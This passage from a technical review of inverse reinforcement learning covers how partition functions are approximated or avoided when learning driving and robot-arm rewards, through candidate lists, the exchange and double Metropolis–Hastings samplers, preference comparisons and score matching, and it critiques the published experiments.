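| SMIRL | Not stated | 80 single trajectories and 150 interacting pairs for training |
| Huang and colleagues | About 30 | 100 highway drivers, with 35 five-second training trajectories each |
| DriveIRL | 50–150 | 182,032 scenarios of 11 seconds, about 556 hours |

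Rosbach and colleagues compared the planner's chosen trajectories with human drives on test roads. Starting from random weights, learning reduced the average distance between them by 73% on the straight road and 43% on the curved one. Starting from weights an expert had tuned by hand, it reduced the distance by 22% and 4%. Learning therefore replaced most of the manual tuning, but on the curved road it barely improved on the expert's weights.

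Huang and colleagues measured how far the predicted position was from the real one after five seconds. The average error was 2.07 metres with a separate reward for each driver and 2.68 metres with a shared one. A standard rule-based traffic model had an error of 4.50 metres, and assuming constant velocity gave 4.99 metres. The comparison with these two baselines gives the learned rewards an advantage, because their error is measured on the best of the three most likely candidates, while each baseline made only one prediction. The comparison between separate and shared rewards does not have this problem.

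### The SMIRL comparison

Wu and colleagues compared SMIRL with three other approximations of Z on recorded traffic at roundabouts: Levine and Koltun's Laplace approximation, guided cost learning, and a method that used only the best trajectory under the current weights. In each cell of the table, the first number is for cars driving freely and the second is for cars merging in front of others.

| Method | Log-likelihood | Average distance from human trajectory (m) | Training time (minutes) |
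|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRL | −239 / −516 | 0.21 / 0.066 | 6 / 5 |
| Best trajectory | −399 / −802 | 0.29 / 0.14 | 1,800 / 1,260 |
| Laplace | −662 / −595 | 0.23 / 0.14 | 60 / 90 |
| Guided cost learning | −1,378 / −1,197 | 3.73 / 1.53 | 40 / 30 |

SMIRL was fast because it generated its candidates only once, which took about a minute for the whole training set. The best-trajectory method had to solve a new optimisation problem for every demonstration each time the weights changed. Generating candidates once is faster in general, but how much faster depends on the optimiser.

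The log-likelihoods are much weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues scored all four methods on candidates from SMIRL's sampler, but the other three rewards had not been fitted to explain a choice among those candidates. An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. The scores appear to be totals over the 33 test trajectories for free driving, which makes SMIRL's average −7.2 per trajectory, or a probability of about 1 in 1,400. A reward of zero makes all candidates equally likely, so it would get the same score with about 1,400 candidates per scene. To score as badly as the Laplace method, it would need about 500 million, far more than a sampler could generate in the reported time. The Laplace reward therefore did worse than a reward of zero on this measure, even though its trajectories were almost as close to the human ones as SMIRL's.

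The scale of the reward probably explains the difference. Under a model with 100 free controls, a demonstration scores on average about 50 units below the best trajectory, as in the quadratic example. If the list contains a smooth trajectory close to the best one, the correct reward for that model gives the demonstration a log-likelihood of about −50. SMIRL fits its weights to lists of smooth trajectories, so it learns a scale that suits them. Fitting one scale factor per method on the same training lists would have shown how much of the difference remained.

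The Laplace baseline may also contain an error. The expansion printed by Wu and colleagues leaves out the factor of ½ in front of the second-order term. If their code also left it out, the learned weights would be twice as large as they should be.

Guided cost learning was at a different disadvantage because its neural network had to learn features from raw trajectories, while the other methods used four hand-made features for free driving and six for merging. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that eighty demonstrations are very few for this. On a new road without interaction, guided cost learning's average error rose from 3.73 to 46.7 metres, while SMIRL's rose from 0.21 to 0.74. Testing a version with the same features as SMIRL would have shown whether the sampler or the reward network caused these errors.

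### Re-distributing the candidates

A planner may produce many nearly identical trajectories in one region and few in another. SMIRL corrects for this by dividing feature space into equal bins and resampling until each bin holds roughly the same number of candidates. This makes the base measure roughly uniform over features, as in LESS, the similarity-based model described earlier.

With re-distribution, the log-likelihood improved from −259 to −239 for free driving and from −557 to −516 for merging. Part of this improvement could be an artefact of scoring the two versions on different lists of candidates, since Wu and colleagues do not say whether they used the same list for both. The improvement of 20 for free driving is 0.61 per trajectory, and discarding 46% of the candidates at random could give the same improvement at a fixed reward.

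The distances do not depend on the list in this way. With re-distribution, the average distance from the human trajectory fell from 0.26 to 0.21 metres for free driving but rose slightly for merging, from 0.067 to 0.072 metres. Re-distribution therefore improved the choice of trajectories under the reward in free driving but not in merging.

Binning also becomes harder as features are added. Ten bins per feature give 10,000 bins for the four features of free driving and a million for the six used in merging. Most will be empty, and resampling cannot fill a bin where the planner produced no trajectory. Replacing a feature with its square or logarithm moves the boundaries of equal-width bins, so how an engineer expresses a feature affects the learned reward.

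### DriveIRL on the road

Phan-Minh and colleagues used 60% of their 556 hours of Las Vegas driving for training and 20% each for validation and testing. They removed recordings with lane changes because they wanted the car to follow traffic well. In simulated tests, DriveIRL had a collision rate of 0.3% without the safety filter and 0.1% with it, compared with 0.5% for a standard car-following model. The other cars replayed their recorded movements, so they could not react to the car being tested.

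The filter assumes that the car follows a candidate for one second and then brakes firmly, while every other vehicle brakes hard. It rejects the candidate if the gap to the vehicle ahead would fall below 1.5 metres. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles on the Las Vegas Strip, and the safety driver intervened twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only where the test rules required it. These distances are too short to measure safety.

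DriveIRL replaces the ordinary likelihood with a focal loss, which multiplies −log P by (1 − P)², where P is the probability of the demonstrated option, so that easy examples count less. This improved driving in simulation, but it distorts the scale of the reward. For example, if drivers choose the first of two options 90% of the time, maximum likelihood gives a reward difference of 2.2, which reproduces the 90%. The focal loss gives a difference of 0.82 and predicts 69%. It still ranks the two options correctly, which is enough for a planner that always takes the highest score, but not for predicting how often people choose each option.

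### When the list does not fit the driver

A recorded trajectory almost never exactly matches a candidate. The published formulas of SMIRL and of Huang and colleagues put the recording's own features in the likelihood but leave the recording out of the sum. The result is not a true probability, and the weights can grow without limit, as they can with other fixed sets of samples. Adding the recording to the sum makes the probability valid, but the learner may then reward features that distinguish recordings from planner output, such as sensor noise.

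Phan-Minh and colleagues got a comfort score of 0.55 when they trained on the recordings themselves and 0.84 when they replaced each recording with its closest candidate. The closest candidates matched the recordings well, with an average error of 0.31 over six seconds on a measure combining position and heading. Huang and colleagues also replaced the recordings, using polynomial curves fitted to them, because the raw movements were too jerky to resemble any candidate.

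Using the closest candidate works badly if the list lacks the manoeuvre that the driver chose. Suppose the planner in the three-option example cannot change lane into the wide gap, and A is the closest candidate to the driver's trajectory. The first gradient is then (0.45, −0.35), so the learned reward favours delay. The mistake does not show up in the likelihood, because A is an ordinary member of the list.

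The damage is smaller if only inferior options are missing. In Freedman and colleagues' grid-world simulations, leaving out some of the demonstrator's options but keeping the best one reduced reward by only 0.04 on average, although it tended to make the robot too confident in its conclusion. They also point out that a choice outside the assumed set is easy to detect and should make the robot fall back on safe behaviour. Replacing the demonstration with its closest candidate hides such a choice, unless one records the distance between them. Rosbach and colleagues limit this distance and drop any planning cycle that exceeds it. The dropped cycles still need to be examined, because they may contain the most abrupt driving.

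Adding more candidates only partly solves the problem. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single target speed and lane may not cover every manoeuvre. For example, their curves do not fit a driver who accelerates to pass a truck and then brakes. The researchers suggest choosing a new target every second, but 33 targets at each of five steps would give about 39 million combinations. This would bring back the exponential growth that the list of candidates was meant to avoid.

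A safety filter can also reverse the sign of a weight. If a filter removes the sharp cut-in C before the learner computes the sum, only A and B remain, and the first gradient changes from (−0.1, −0.1) to (−0.3, 0.1). The driver's choice now looks like a preference for closeness, because B is closer to other cars than A. One step of size 10 gives θ = (−3, 1), and a planner that used this reward without the filter would choose the cut-in. Keeping unsafe candidates in the sum as options the driver rejected avoids this.

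Unsafe candidates should not represent the demonstration, because a trajectory can be very close to a safe human one and still hit the car in front. When Phan-Minh and colleagues allowed a possibly unsafe candidate to represent it, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.1% to 3.6%.

The candidate list also depends on how other traffic is predicted. In the main model of Huang and colleagues, surrounding cars brake if the simulated car moves into their way. When these cars instead repeated their recorded movements, the average training log-likelihood of the personal models improved from −2.06 to −2.02, but their test error rose from 2.07 to 2.15 metres. With a shared reward, the test error rose from 2.68 to 3.17 metres. When the surrounding cars cannot react, many reasonable lane changes end in collisions, so the training fit improves because the list contains fewer plausible alternatives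 to the demonstration.

The learned reward therefore depends on the planner and traffic model that produced the candidates. Huang and colleagues say that their reward is somewhat tailored to scoring their candidates and may not work in ordinary reinforcement learning. An optimiser that isn't limited to the candidates can find trajectories that have high learned reward but resemble none of them. Changing the traffic model also affects accuracy. When the researchers replaced the recorded traffic with a forecast at test time, the error rose from 2.07 to 2.32 metres for the personal rewards, but only from 2.68 to 2.72 metres for the shared reward.

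### Whether drivers choose from a short list

Huang and colleagues defend the finite list as a description of how people drive. They assume that a driver imagines several possible trajectories, anticipates their results, and selects one with a probability that depends on its reward. If this is true, the correct normalising constant is the sum over candidates rather than the continuous integral.

This is plausible for decisions such as changing lane or yielding. It is less plausible that drivers compare 11 target speeds in each lane, spaced one metre per second apart. The defence also requires the planner's list to match the options the driver considered, which nobody observed. Good predictions do not show that drivers choose from a finite list, because such a list can predict well even if it only roughly approximates a continuous choice. Modelling discrete decisions separately from continuous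 trajectories, as in the hierarchical method described earlier, would keep the assumption only where it is plausible.

### Newer generators

Some recent work uses much the same method. *HAD-Gen* (2025) approximates Z with a limited number of generated trajectories to reconstruct drivers' rewards, which it uses to produce realistic traffic scenarios. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fits a softmax over a planner's samples and represents the driver by the sample closest to the driver's actual trajectory. It requires every cost weight to be non-negative, which would prevent the reversed sign in the filter example.

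Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) observed that most of DriveIRL's candidates accelerated or braked too much for the situation, and that sometimes none of them was suitable. *TreeIRL*, the direct successor to DriveIRL, replaces the fixed list of candidates with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates sequences of actions and spends more time on those that have gone well so far. The search chooses among five levels of jerk every half second for eight seconds, which allows about 150 billion sequences. From these, 400 search iterations produce 100 candidates in about 10 milliseconds. The researchers trained the scoring network on 1,360 hours of human driving.

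They then tested four planners on public roads in Las Vegas:

| Planner | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per report of slow driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 87.9 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Tree search alone | 115.8 | 7.7 | More than 115.8 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 17.9 | 134.2 |

Better candidates made a large difference. The learned score did too, since TreeIRL went more than twice as far between takeovers as tree search alone. Counting all safety takeovers, TreeIRL improved on DriveIRL by a factor of about 12. Tomov and colleagues describe the safety improvement as about two orders of magnitude, which is true only for some kinds of failure. Many of the takeovers would not have ended in a collision, according to later simulations. The planners used different software to turn trajectories into steering and braking, and the tests covered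 only lane following.

Tree search selects candidates with a hand-written reward for comfort, speed and clearance. The learned score is fitted to trajectories that this reward already favours, so it is a correction to the hand-written reward. Using the learned score with another planner would lose the preferences built into the search, a drawback for reward learning that the road tests do not measure.

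Other recent systems use neural networks to generate trajectories. *GoIRL* (2025) runs maximum-entropy IRL before generating trajectories instead of after. It runs IRL on a grid, where soft value iteration is feasible, and then uses a neural network to turn the resulting plans into smooth curves. *RAD-2* (2026) trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into trajectories step by step, and a second network that ranks them. *FlowR2A* (2026) gives a reason to use a learned generator, since most of the 8,192 trajectories in its fixed vocabulary scored poorly in an example scene.

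*Benchmarking Generative Trajectory Models for Active-Inference Control* (2026) reports that learned generators succeeded in most control trials with only eight candidates, while a standard random search with the same number always failed. Random search became viable when it could simulate many more trajectories. However, *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) warns that a learned candidate with a high score may begin with a step that is impossible from the current state, and recommends judging feasibility separately from value.

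These results concern control, and a generator that works well for control can still be unsuitable for IRL. If a network imitates human drivers perfectly, its candidates have the same average features as the demonstrations, so the gradient is zero at θ = 0 and the softmax learns no reward. Imperfect imitation also causes an error. In the quadratic example, if the true weight is 4 and the generator produces unlimited candidates from the model with weight 3, the learned θ without importance weights is 4 − 3 = 1. Importance weights would correct this in principle, but they require the generator's density, which usually takes a lot of computation for a diffusion model, and they become uneven again when there are many controls.

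## Inferring a distribution over rewards when the partition function is unknown

Most of the methods so far return a single θ. A few demonstrations usually fit many values of θ almost equally well, and a robot that knows how wide the range is can ask for another demonstration where it matters. Bayesian reward learning estimates this range. It starts with a prior distribution P(θ) over rewards, and N independent demonstrations from the same start turn it into the posterior

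P(θ | τ₁, …, τ_N) = P(θ) exp(Σᵢ R(τᵢ, θ)) / [C · Z(θ)^N].

The constant C is an integral over all rewards that makes the posterior integrate to one. Z(θ) is an integral over all trajectories, and it is different for every reward. Posteriors with both integrals are called doubly intractable, a name that comes from *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay, 2012; first published in 2006). Sampling exactly from an ordinary intractable posterior takes infinitely many steps, and in a doubly intractable one each step also includes a computation that nobody can carry out.

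The standard tool for the first problem is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. From the current θ it proposes a nearby θ′ and moves there with probability min(1, a). If proposals are equally likely in both directions, a is the ratio of the two posterior densities:

a = [P(θ′)/P(θ)] · exp(Σᵢ [R(τᵢ, θ′) − R(τᵢ, θ)]) · [Z(θ)/Z(θ′)]^N

The values of θ that the sampler visits eventually follow the posterior. C cancels in a, but the partition functions do not, and each proposal θ′ requires a new one, Z(θ′). Raising the ratio Z(θ)/Z(θ′) to the power N also magnifies any error in it. With ten demonstrations, an error of 0.1 in log Z(θ) − log Z(θ′) changes a by a factor of e.

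### Three substitutes for Z in the cup example

Hoegerman and Losey's cup example, used earlier to test the maximum, also shows what happens when a robot ignores Z. The two rewards are −5(s + 1) for a horizontal cup and −(π/2 − s) for a vertical one, and the robot initially considers them equally likely. The table gives the calculated probability that the person wants the cup horizontal, with β = 1.

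| Angle shown | Exact Z | Z ignored | Maximum in place of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 95% | 3% | 83% |
| 15° | 80% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 30° | 45% | 0.1% | 17% |

A robot that ignores Z infers that a person holding the cup perfectly horizontal wants it vertical. The horizontal reward peaks at −5 and the vertical reward at 0. This offset of 5 doesn't affect anyone's behaviour, but the robot counts it as evidence for the vertical reward. The exact Z removes the offset, and so does the maximum. The error that remains with the maximum comes from the width of each peak, as in the earlier Laplace analysis.

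Averaging exp(R) over uniformly drawn angles approaches the exact column as the number of samples grows. With only ten samples, Hoegerman and Losey found that this average did better than the maximum at β = 0.5 and worse at β = 5. The change is explained by the average's relative error, which for the horizontal reward is about 32% at β = 0.5 and 136% at β = 5. At β = 5, angles below 0.1 radians supply 92% of Z, and about half of all sets of ten samples contain no such angle. The cup angle is one-dimensional, but the number of uniform samples needed grows exponentially with the number of controls.

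### When Z can be ignored

If Z has the same value for every θ, it cancels from the posterior. Hoegerman and Losey state a condition for this when the reward is linear and θ has length one: the feature vectors of all possible trajectories must form a sphere centred at zero.

The stated condition is not quite right. Z is guaranteed to be constant if the volume of trajectories is spread over feature space in the same way in every direction. This doesn't require a sphere, since feature vectors that evenly fill a disc centred at zero also give the same Z in every direction. Nor is a sphere enough, because if most trajectories crowd onto one side of it, Z is larger when θ points that way.

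Neither version holds often. Effort, jerk and distance to an obstacle are never negative, so their averages cannot be zero. A robot arm that stays low and level has height and tilt features near zero, while one that rises and tips has large values of both, so the feature vectors have different lengths. Shifting and rescaling the features to have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations under the base measure helps when rewards vary little, because log Z is then constant up to second order in θ. But the rewards of trajectories with many controls vary by tens of units, so the higher-order terms matter.

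### Cancelling Z with a simulated trajectory

The way round the problem begins with an identity. Let w be a trajectory drawn from the model under the proposed reward θ′. Then

E[exp(R(w, θ) − R(w, θ′))] = ∫ [exp(R(w, θ′))/Z(θ′)] · exp(R(w, θ) − R(w, θ′)) dw = Z(θ)/Z(θ′).

A single draw therefore gives an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of the ratio that Metropolis–Hastings needs. The exchange algorithm of Murray and colleagues puts this estimate directly into the acceptance rule. For one demonstration τ,

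a = P(θ′) exp(R(τ, θ′) + R(w, θ)) / [P(θ) exp(R(τ, θ) + R(w, θ′))].

One would expect the noise to distort the result, but it does not. Consider how often the chain, once it follows the posterior, is at θ, proposes θ′, draws w and accepts. Leaving out C and the probability of the proposal, which is the same in both directions, this frequency is

[P(θ) exp(R(τ, θ))/Z(θ)] · [exp(R(w, θ′))/Z(θ′)] · min(1, a)

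= min{ P(θ) exp(R(τ, θ) + R(w, θ′)), P(θ′) exp(R(τ, θ′) + R(w, θ)) } / [Z(θ) Z(θ′)].

Swapping θ and θ′ leaves the last line unchanged. Moves from θ to θ′ therefore balance moves from θ′ to θ for every w, so the chain leaves the posterior exactly invariant.

For a linear reward, the rule is easy to read:

log a = log[P(θ′)/P(θ)] + (θ′ − θ)ᵀ(f(τ) − f(w)).

If the demonstration has less jerk than the simulated trajectory, the chain tends to accept a stronger penalty on jerk. The feature-matching gradient f̄ − E_θ[f] makes the same comparison, but with the average over trajectories instead of one random trajectory.

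### The rule for several demonstrations

With N demonstrations the posterior contains Z(θ)^N, and exact cancellation takes N independent simulated trajectories w₁, …, w_N:

log a = log[P(θ′)/P(θ)] + Σᵢ (θ′ − θ)ᵀ(f(τᵢ) − f(wᵢ)).

*Exact and Approximate MCMC for Doubly-intractable Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra, 2025) gives the rule in this form. Murray and colleagues also drew N exact samples for N observations in their test problem, which has the same form as the quadratic example. If the demonstrations start from different states, each wᵢ must start from the same state as its τᵢ.

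Hoegerman and Losey's published rule draws one trajectory w and uses it N times. Z(θ) and Z(θ′) still cancel in the formula, but the balance argument fails because the algorithm draws w with probability P(w | θ′), while the rule uses P(w | θ′)^N as that probability.

The cup example shows how much this can matter. Suppose three people hold the cup at an average of 20 degrees, with β = 1, and the chain jumps between the two rewards. These are exact calculations of the chain's long-run behaviour:

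| Demonstrations, averaging 20° | Horizontal, N separate draws | Horizontal, one draw reused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 93% | 65% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 61% |

With the reused draw, the robot never becomes sure, however many people it watches, because the draw's noise grows as fast as the evidence.

This is a severe test because the two rewards are far apart. Hoegerman and Losey propose values of θ near the current one, which makes the error smaller. If the features and the posterior for a single weight are Gaussian, steps of one posterior standard deviation make the sampled distribution about 19% too wide with three demonstrations and 50% with ten. Steps a tenth as long reduce the excess to about 2% with three demonstrations, but the chain then needs roughly a hundred times as many steps to cover the same range. The centre of the distribution is still correct in this symmetric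 case, so an experiment that scores only the average θ would barely show the error. But a robot that uses the spread to decide when to ask for help would ask too often.

Correcting the rule is straightforward but requires N simulated trajectories per proposal instead of one. Averaging several estimates of the ratio to reduce noise is not a safe alternative. *Bayesian inference for spatio-temporal hidden Markov models using the exchange algorithm* (2025) explains that such a chain is guaranteed to follow the posterior only with a single estimate or in the limit of infinitely many.

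### The inner chain

The exchange algorithm needs exact draws from P(w | θ′). For trajectories, these are available mainly on small grids and in linear-quadratic problems, where Z is computable anyway. Double Metropolis–Hastings, which Liang introduced in 2010, replaces the exact draw with the final sample from a second Markov chain. Hoegerman and Losey start this inner chain at a randomly chosen demonstration. At each step they perturb the trajectory slightly and accept the new one with probability min(1, exp(β × change in reward under θ′)). Z cancels in this probability because θ′ stays fixed while the trajectory changes.

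Starting at a demonstration is convenient but biases short chains. With one demonstration and no inner steps, w equals τ, all the reward terms cancel, and the "posterior" is the prior. In the quadratic example, if each inner chain starts at its own demonstration and closes only half the gap between that demonstration's effort and the model's average, an outer chain with small steps behaves as if there were half as many demonstrations. Too short an inner chain therefore also makes the robot too uncertain.

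Park and Haran (2017), in *Bayesian Inference in the Presence of Intractable Normalizing Functions*, suggest setting the number of inner steps to a multiple of the data size, for instance five times, then running again with ten times to see whether the answer changes. For a trajectory with 100 controls, five times means 500 steps. With three demonstrations and 10,000 proposed rewards, the corrected rule would need 15 million simulated trajectories. *A Delayed Acceptance Auxiliary Variable MCMC for Spatial Models* (2025) also reports that double Metropolis–Hastings is reliable with a suitable inner chain, but that higher-dimensional data require a longer chain.

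Comparing two inner chain lengths is worthwhile because the usual convergence checks do not detect this error. They test whether the outer chain has settled into its own long-run distribution, which is not the posterior. Haran, Kang and Park (2026) say in *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions* that the method still has no theoretical guarantee that applies in practice, since the theory requires the inner and outer chains to grow long together, but they consider it efficient and relatively easy to build.

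Adaptive exchange is an alternative that becomes exact in the long run without needing exact draws. It builds up a store of data simulated at preselected values of θ, then draws w from that store with suitable weights. For a linear reward, the store need only hold feature vectors. Park and Haran warn that the preselected values must cover the important region of θ and that neighbouring values must produce overlapping data. Meeting both conditions is manageable with three or four reward weights but difficult with thirty.

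### Experiments with simulated and real people

Hoegerman and Losey tested double Metropolis–Hastings in 2023 on three simulated robot tasks, each with two reward features. In Push, the robot traded off how far it moved a box against how far its hand travelled. In Close, the robot traded off the angle of a door against the robot's height above the table, and in Pour, it traded off the tilt of a cup against the length of its movement. For each task, 100 simulated people with random rewards each gave three demonstrations, drawn from the maximum-entropy model itself. The score was the distance between the true θ and the average of the sampled values.

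Double Metropolis–Hastings had the lowest average error in every task, at both β = 5 and β = 25. The results for Push at β = 5 illustrate the size of the advantage. The last column is converted from the t statistic, assuming the differences are roughly normal.

| Compared with | t(99) | Share of simulated people for whom double Metropolis–Hastings was closer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring Z | 7.8 | 78% |
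| Uniform samples | 3.0 | 62% |
| Maximum | 3.7 | 64% |

The improvement over ignoring Z is large, and the other two improvements are modest. The test conditions were also favourable, since the robot had the demonstrators' true β and an accurate model of each task. All the scores use the average θ, so they do not show whether the sampled distributions had the right width.

The researchers then asked ten people to correct a real robot arm by pushing it. The tasks, each with three or four features, were pressing a button while avoiding an obstacle, handing over coffee, and pushing a box. For each of three values of θ per task, participants watched the ideal movement and then tried to convey it.

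People often use one correction to repair the previous one, so the study also tested a model that treats the whole sequence as a single choice. Its reward penalizes the squared distance between successive trajectories, and its partition function integrates over entire sequences. This model learned θ more accurately. The reported statistic is F(1, 29) = 10.1 with p < .001, but that F value corresponds to p ≈ .004, and the 29 degrees of freedom count each person's three tasks as independent. With this model, double Metropolis–Hastings had lower error than each alternative, and the resulting movements lost less of the intended reward (p < .001 for both). The dependent model also avoids the problem of the reused draw, because the whole sequence has one partition function and exact cancellation therefore requires only one simulated sequence.

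Hoegerman and Losey report that double Metropolis–Hastings took 20% longer than the sampling and maximum methods for the same number of iterations on the cup example, where a "trajectory" is a single angle. For a robot arm, the running time depends almost entirely on how many inner steps the method needs.

### Markov chains over whole trajectories

The inner chain can also be useful by itself, because running it at the current θ produces trajectories whose average features estimate E_θ[f], so ordinary maximum-likelihood learning can proceed without Z. In 2016, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues did this for groups of pedestrians in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They represented everyone's paths jointly as smooth curves with a finite number of control points, and penalised travel time, speed, acceleration, and closeness to walls and other people.

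Small random perturbations explore a high-dimensional space of trajectories slowly. Hybrid Monte Carlo, also called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, allows much longer moves, but requires differentiable features. Each step gives the trajectory's parameters a random momentum and simulates their motion as if they were a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is the cost. The gradient of the cost steers the motion towards likely trajectories, and a Metropolis–Hastings test at the end corrects for errors in the simulation.

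The chain still had trouble moving between separate routes. To switch from passing someone on the left to passing on the right, it has to go through very unlikely trajectories in which the two people collide or nearly collide. The earlier example R = −θ(u² − 1)² has the same structure. At θ = 10, the density midway between the two peaks is about 22,000 times lower than at the peaks, so a chain with small steps rarely crosses. If it never crosses, its samples look well mixed but cover only one route.

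Kretzschmar and colleagues therefore ran a separate chain for each homotopy class, a set of trajectories that can be deformed into one another without a collision. Each chain started at the most likely trajectory in its class. They computed the probability of each class with a second maximum-entropy model, using features such as which side people pass on, whether someone walks through a group, and the cost of the best trajectory in the class. The number of classes grows exponentially with the number of people and obstacles, so they kept only those that arise from the shortest routes.

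This solves the stalling by changing the model. A route's probability now depends on separately learned weights, and the route's width affects that probability only if some feature captures width. This is reasonable if people first choose a side and then a path.

They fitted the model to 81 joint trajectories of four people in a laboratory and 71 from a hotel entrance. In cross-validation it predicted positions better than two standard models of pedestrian motion, and better than an earlier version that used only the best trajectory in each class. Ten judges also watched animations of recorded and generated movement. They judged 79% of the recorded trajectories to be human, compared with 68% of the new model's, 40% of the best-trajectory version's and 35% of those from one of the standard models. Sampling was too slow for a moving robot, so their wheelchair followed the most likely trajectory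 and replanned five times a second.

Double Metropolis–Hastings has the same weakness, but the effect is harder to see. In the earlier example, 90% of drivers pass an obstacle on the right. If each inner chain starts at a demonstration and stays on the same side of the obstacle, the simulated trajectories pass on the right exactly as often as the real ones, whatever the proposed reward. The terms for passing on the right then cancel, so the posterior for that preference is the same as the prior. Starting the inner chains on different routes does not solve this unless they can also move between routes in the right proportions.

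### Bayesian IRL in 2025 and 2026

Most recent Bayesian work avoids the trajectory integral by modelling one action at a time. The probability of action u in state x is proportional to exp(βQ*(x, u)), where Q* is the best total reward achievable after taking that action. With a finite list of actions, the normaliser is a short sum. Unlike the maximum-entropy model, this one assumes that the demonstrator will act perfectly from the next step on, so the two can lead to different reward scales. The main difficulty is now computing Q*, which requires solving a control problem for every proposed reward.

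This is feasible on a small grid. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, infer how many different rewards a mixed group of demonstrators has, using Metropolis–Hastings for the weights and soft value iteration for the action values. On a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, the method correctly sorted all 20 demonstrations from two kinds of demonstrator in 134 seconds. With three kinds, it found the right number but misassigned many demonstrations because different rewards often led to similar paths. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo over rewards or action values to decide which demonstration to request next. It reports that a faster method, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior, gave uncertainty estimates too unreliable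 for this purpose.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make that faster approach more reliable by reversing the order of inference, much as Dvijotham and Todorov did in 2010. A neural network represents a Gaussian distribution over the action values, and the reward follows from

r(x, u) = Q*(x, u) − γ E[max over u′ of Q*(x′, u′)],

so nobody has to solve a control problem for each reward. The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, and the average of a softmax over them has no closed form, so the method approximates both.

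The new method was tested on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with a slower Markov chain method as the reference. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of states, compared with 88.8% for the reference and 52.1% for the earlier fast method. The new method also learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels, scoring 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, against 20.0 and 740 for a strong method that doesn't estimate uncertainty. The games have no reference posterior, so these scores measure the quality of play, not whether the intervals are right.

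All of these tests had a finite set of actions. With continuous controls, the sum over actions becomes an integral over the controls at a single step. A small grid is enough to approximate this integral for a car's steering and acceleration, but a grid over the seven torques of a robot arm is again very large.

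## Objectives that do not need the partition function

Double Metropolis–Hastings cancels Z but requires simulating new trajectories for every proposed reward. Other methods avoid Z by fitting something other than the likelihood of whole trajectories. Some fit a reward to human comparisons of pairs of trajectories. Others match the gradient of the log-probability, estimate the demonstrator's policy before the reward, or search for rewards under which the demonstrator is optimal. Each needs something maximum likelihood does not, such as labels or much broader data.

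### Comparing two trajectories

Suppose a person sees two trajectories A and B that start from the same state, and picks one with odds equal to the ratio of their probabilities under the model. Z cancels from this ratio, so

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B, θ) − R(A, θ))).

For a linear reward, this is logistic regression on the feature differences f(A) − f(B), and its log-likelihood is concave in θ. The number of similar trajectories also no longer affects the learned reward. If the indifferent drivers in the earlier lane example compare one trajectory of each kind and choose each equally often, the learned reward difference is zero instead of 2.2.

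The main drawback is the number of labels needed. In a constructed calculation for the quadratic example with d = 100, one demonstration determines θ about as precisely as 400 comparisons between random draws from the model. Even if every pair differs by the ideal amount, about 2.4 units of reward, matching one demonstration takes 114 comparisons. Demonstrations are more informative here because each contains 100 separate controls, while a comparison yields a single yes or no. Comparisons do much better for a choice between routes. If 90% of drivers pass an obstacle on the right, one comparison between two otherwise equal trajectories, one on each side, is exactly as informative about that preference as one demonstration.

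The formula also assumes that people consider only the two trajectories they are shown. A driver who would have changed lane into a wide gap, but is shown only staying behind and cutting in, may pick whichever looks more like that lane change. The scale of θ now reflects how consistently people judge trajectories instead of how precisely they drive, so it may differ from the scale learned from demonstrations.

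Each demonstration can be treated as preferred to a generated trajectory, which avoids the need for labels. The likelihood used by Mehrdad and colleagues has this two-option form when its sum contains only the demonstration and the latest planned trajectory. But if the generated trajectories come from a distribution q, the learned reward is R − log q instead of R. Unweighted candidates from a learned generator cause the same error. Correcting it requires the density q, which the classifier that learns log Z as its constant also needs.

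### Matching slopes instead of probabilities

Z also disappears if we differentiate with respect to the controls. Since log P(u | θ) = R(u, θ) − log Z(θ), and Z does not depend on u,

∇_u log P(u | θ) = ∇_u R(u, θ).

Statisticians call this gradient the score. Score matching, which Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, chooses θ to bring the model's score as close as possible to the score of the distribution p that produced the demonstrations:

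minimise ½ E_p‖∇_u R(u, θ) − ∇_u log p(u)‖².

Nobody knows ∇_u log p. But after multiplying out the square, only one term contains both ∇_u log p and θ, and integration by parts turns it into the average curvature of the reward. Up to a constant, the objective becomes

J(θ) = average over demonstrations of (½‖g‖² + tr H),

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the reward with respect to the controls. In the quadratic example, g = −θu and tr H = −θd, so J(θ) = ½θ²m − θd. Its minimum is at θ = d/m = 4, the maximum-likelihood answer. For any linear reward, J is a quadratic function of θ, and fitting it means solving one linear system with as many equations as features.

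These are the same derivatives that a Laplace approximation at the demonstrations uses, but score matching does not fit a Gaussian. For the two-peaked reward R = −θ(u² − 1)² with a true θ of 10, score matching estimates θ as 10 given plenty of data, while a Gaussian fitted at a peak gives 9.5. Demonstrations where the reward curves upwards cause no special trouble, because score matching only averages their curvature with that of the others.

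*Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data* (2026) extends the idea to Bayesian inference. It builds a posterior from the equations that set the slope of J to zero, so no ratio of partition functions arises.

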